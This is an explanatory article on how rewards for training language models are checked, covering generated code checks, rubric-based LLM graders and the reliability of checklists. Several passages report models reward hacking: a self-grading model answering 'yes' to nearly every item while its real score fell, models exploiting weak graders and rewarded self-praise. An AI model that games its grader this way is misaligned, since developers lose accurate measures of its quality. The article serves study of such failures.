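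Generated checks often test the wrong thing. *Veritas* (2026) describes one meant to confirm that a customer-service agent had verified a customer's identity. It accepted a conversation that mentioned a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. Another check, for a program that locates damage in a plate, tested only whether the answer was in the right form, so it accepted a placeholder that always answered "the centre". A better check put damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

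### A readable rubric and its opaque grader

For open-ended tasks, developers more often write the criteria in plain language and have an LLM decide whether a response meets each one. A rubric for medical answers might include "tells the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days". The reward is the share of criteria met, usually weighted by importance. An auditor can read every criterion but can't inspect how the LLM decides whether a response meets it.

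Splitting a judgment into items can make it more reliable, because independent mistakes partly cancel out, but a response then gets partial credit even if it fails overall. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when the benefit outweighs this drawback.

Suppose a response should meet five requirements, and a grader judges each one correctly 90% of the time. A response that meets only one gets an average score of (0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.26. If a response must meet all five to pass, the correct score is 0, and the mean squared error is 0.26² + 0.018 ≈ 0.09, where 0.018 is the variance of the score. A grader that gives a single verdict and wrongly accepts 20% of failed responses has an error of 0.20, so the checklist is more accurate. For a response that meets four of the five, the checklist's average score is 0.74 and its error is 0.57, so the single verdict is more accurate.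 Checklists are therefore least reliable on near misses, which become more common as a model improves.

In one set of experiments, training with checklist rewards improved a model's score on an instruction-following test with exact rules by up to 11.1 points. When the model being trained also graded itself without safeguards, it learned to answer "yes" to almost every checklist item. Its measured reward rose, while its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

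A separate grader can also be exploited. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes models trained on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three leading models check the criteria for which a model had newly earned credit. With the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. A developer who knew this could split such criteria in two.

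Reading the rubric does not reveal a grader's other preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers deliberately added a bonus of 0.5 for a feature unrelated to the criteria, such as self-praise. Training on health questions raised a model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The model exploited the added bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116 but did not exploit the one for self-praise until step 478. Early in training, the favoured words tended to appear in good responses and self-praise in bad ones.

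### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that three leading models using the rubric preferred the medical answers of a model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

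The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of them were wrong.

The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their preference doesn't prove the answers got worse. Scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by doctors, kept rising during the same training. But that benchmark also gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain, so it could have the same weakness.

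Developers have started to work on both problems. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't optimise against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training.

### Reviewing checks and exploiting them

An auditor can test a readable check on its own, show which line is wrong, and confirm that a correction works. Retraining an LLM judge or changing its prompt can fix one mistake and cause others that nobody notices. Reviewing each readable check individually doesn't show what the checks accept together, but an auditor can usually work that out when there are only three or four short functions.

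The same predictability helps a model exploit the checks. An LLM judge may accept a particular kind of bad answer 60% of the time, while a faulty program accepts it every time. The exposure measure multiplies how often a model produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it, so a loophole in code is worse by that measure than one in an LLM judge if the model produces both flaws equally often. A wrong flight date would earn full reward whenever the model made that mistake. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using their checks as a training reward but have not tried it, so nobody knows how well the checks would resist exploitation.

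For now, readable checks can replace a learned evaluator where someone can state the requirements and a program can test whether the output meets them. On other tasks, they can reduce how much the evaluator has to decide. Suppose an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong outputs, or 100 out of 1,000. If readable checks first reject 600 of those, the evaluator would accept about 40 of the remaining 400, provided the 10% rate still holds. The remaining outputs may be harder to judge, because the checks have already removed the obvious failures. An auditor should therefore measure the evaluator's error rate on outputs that pass the checks.
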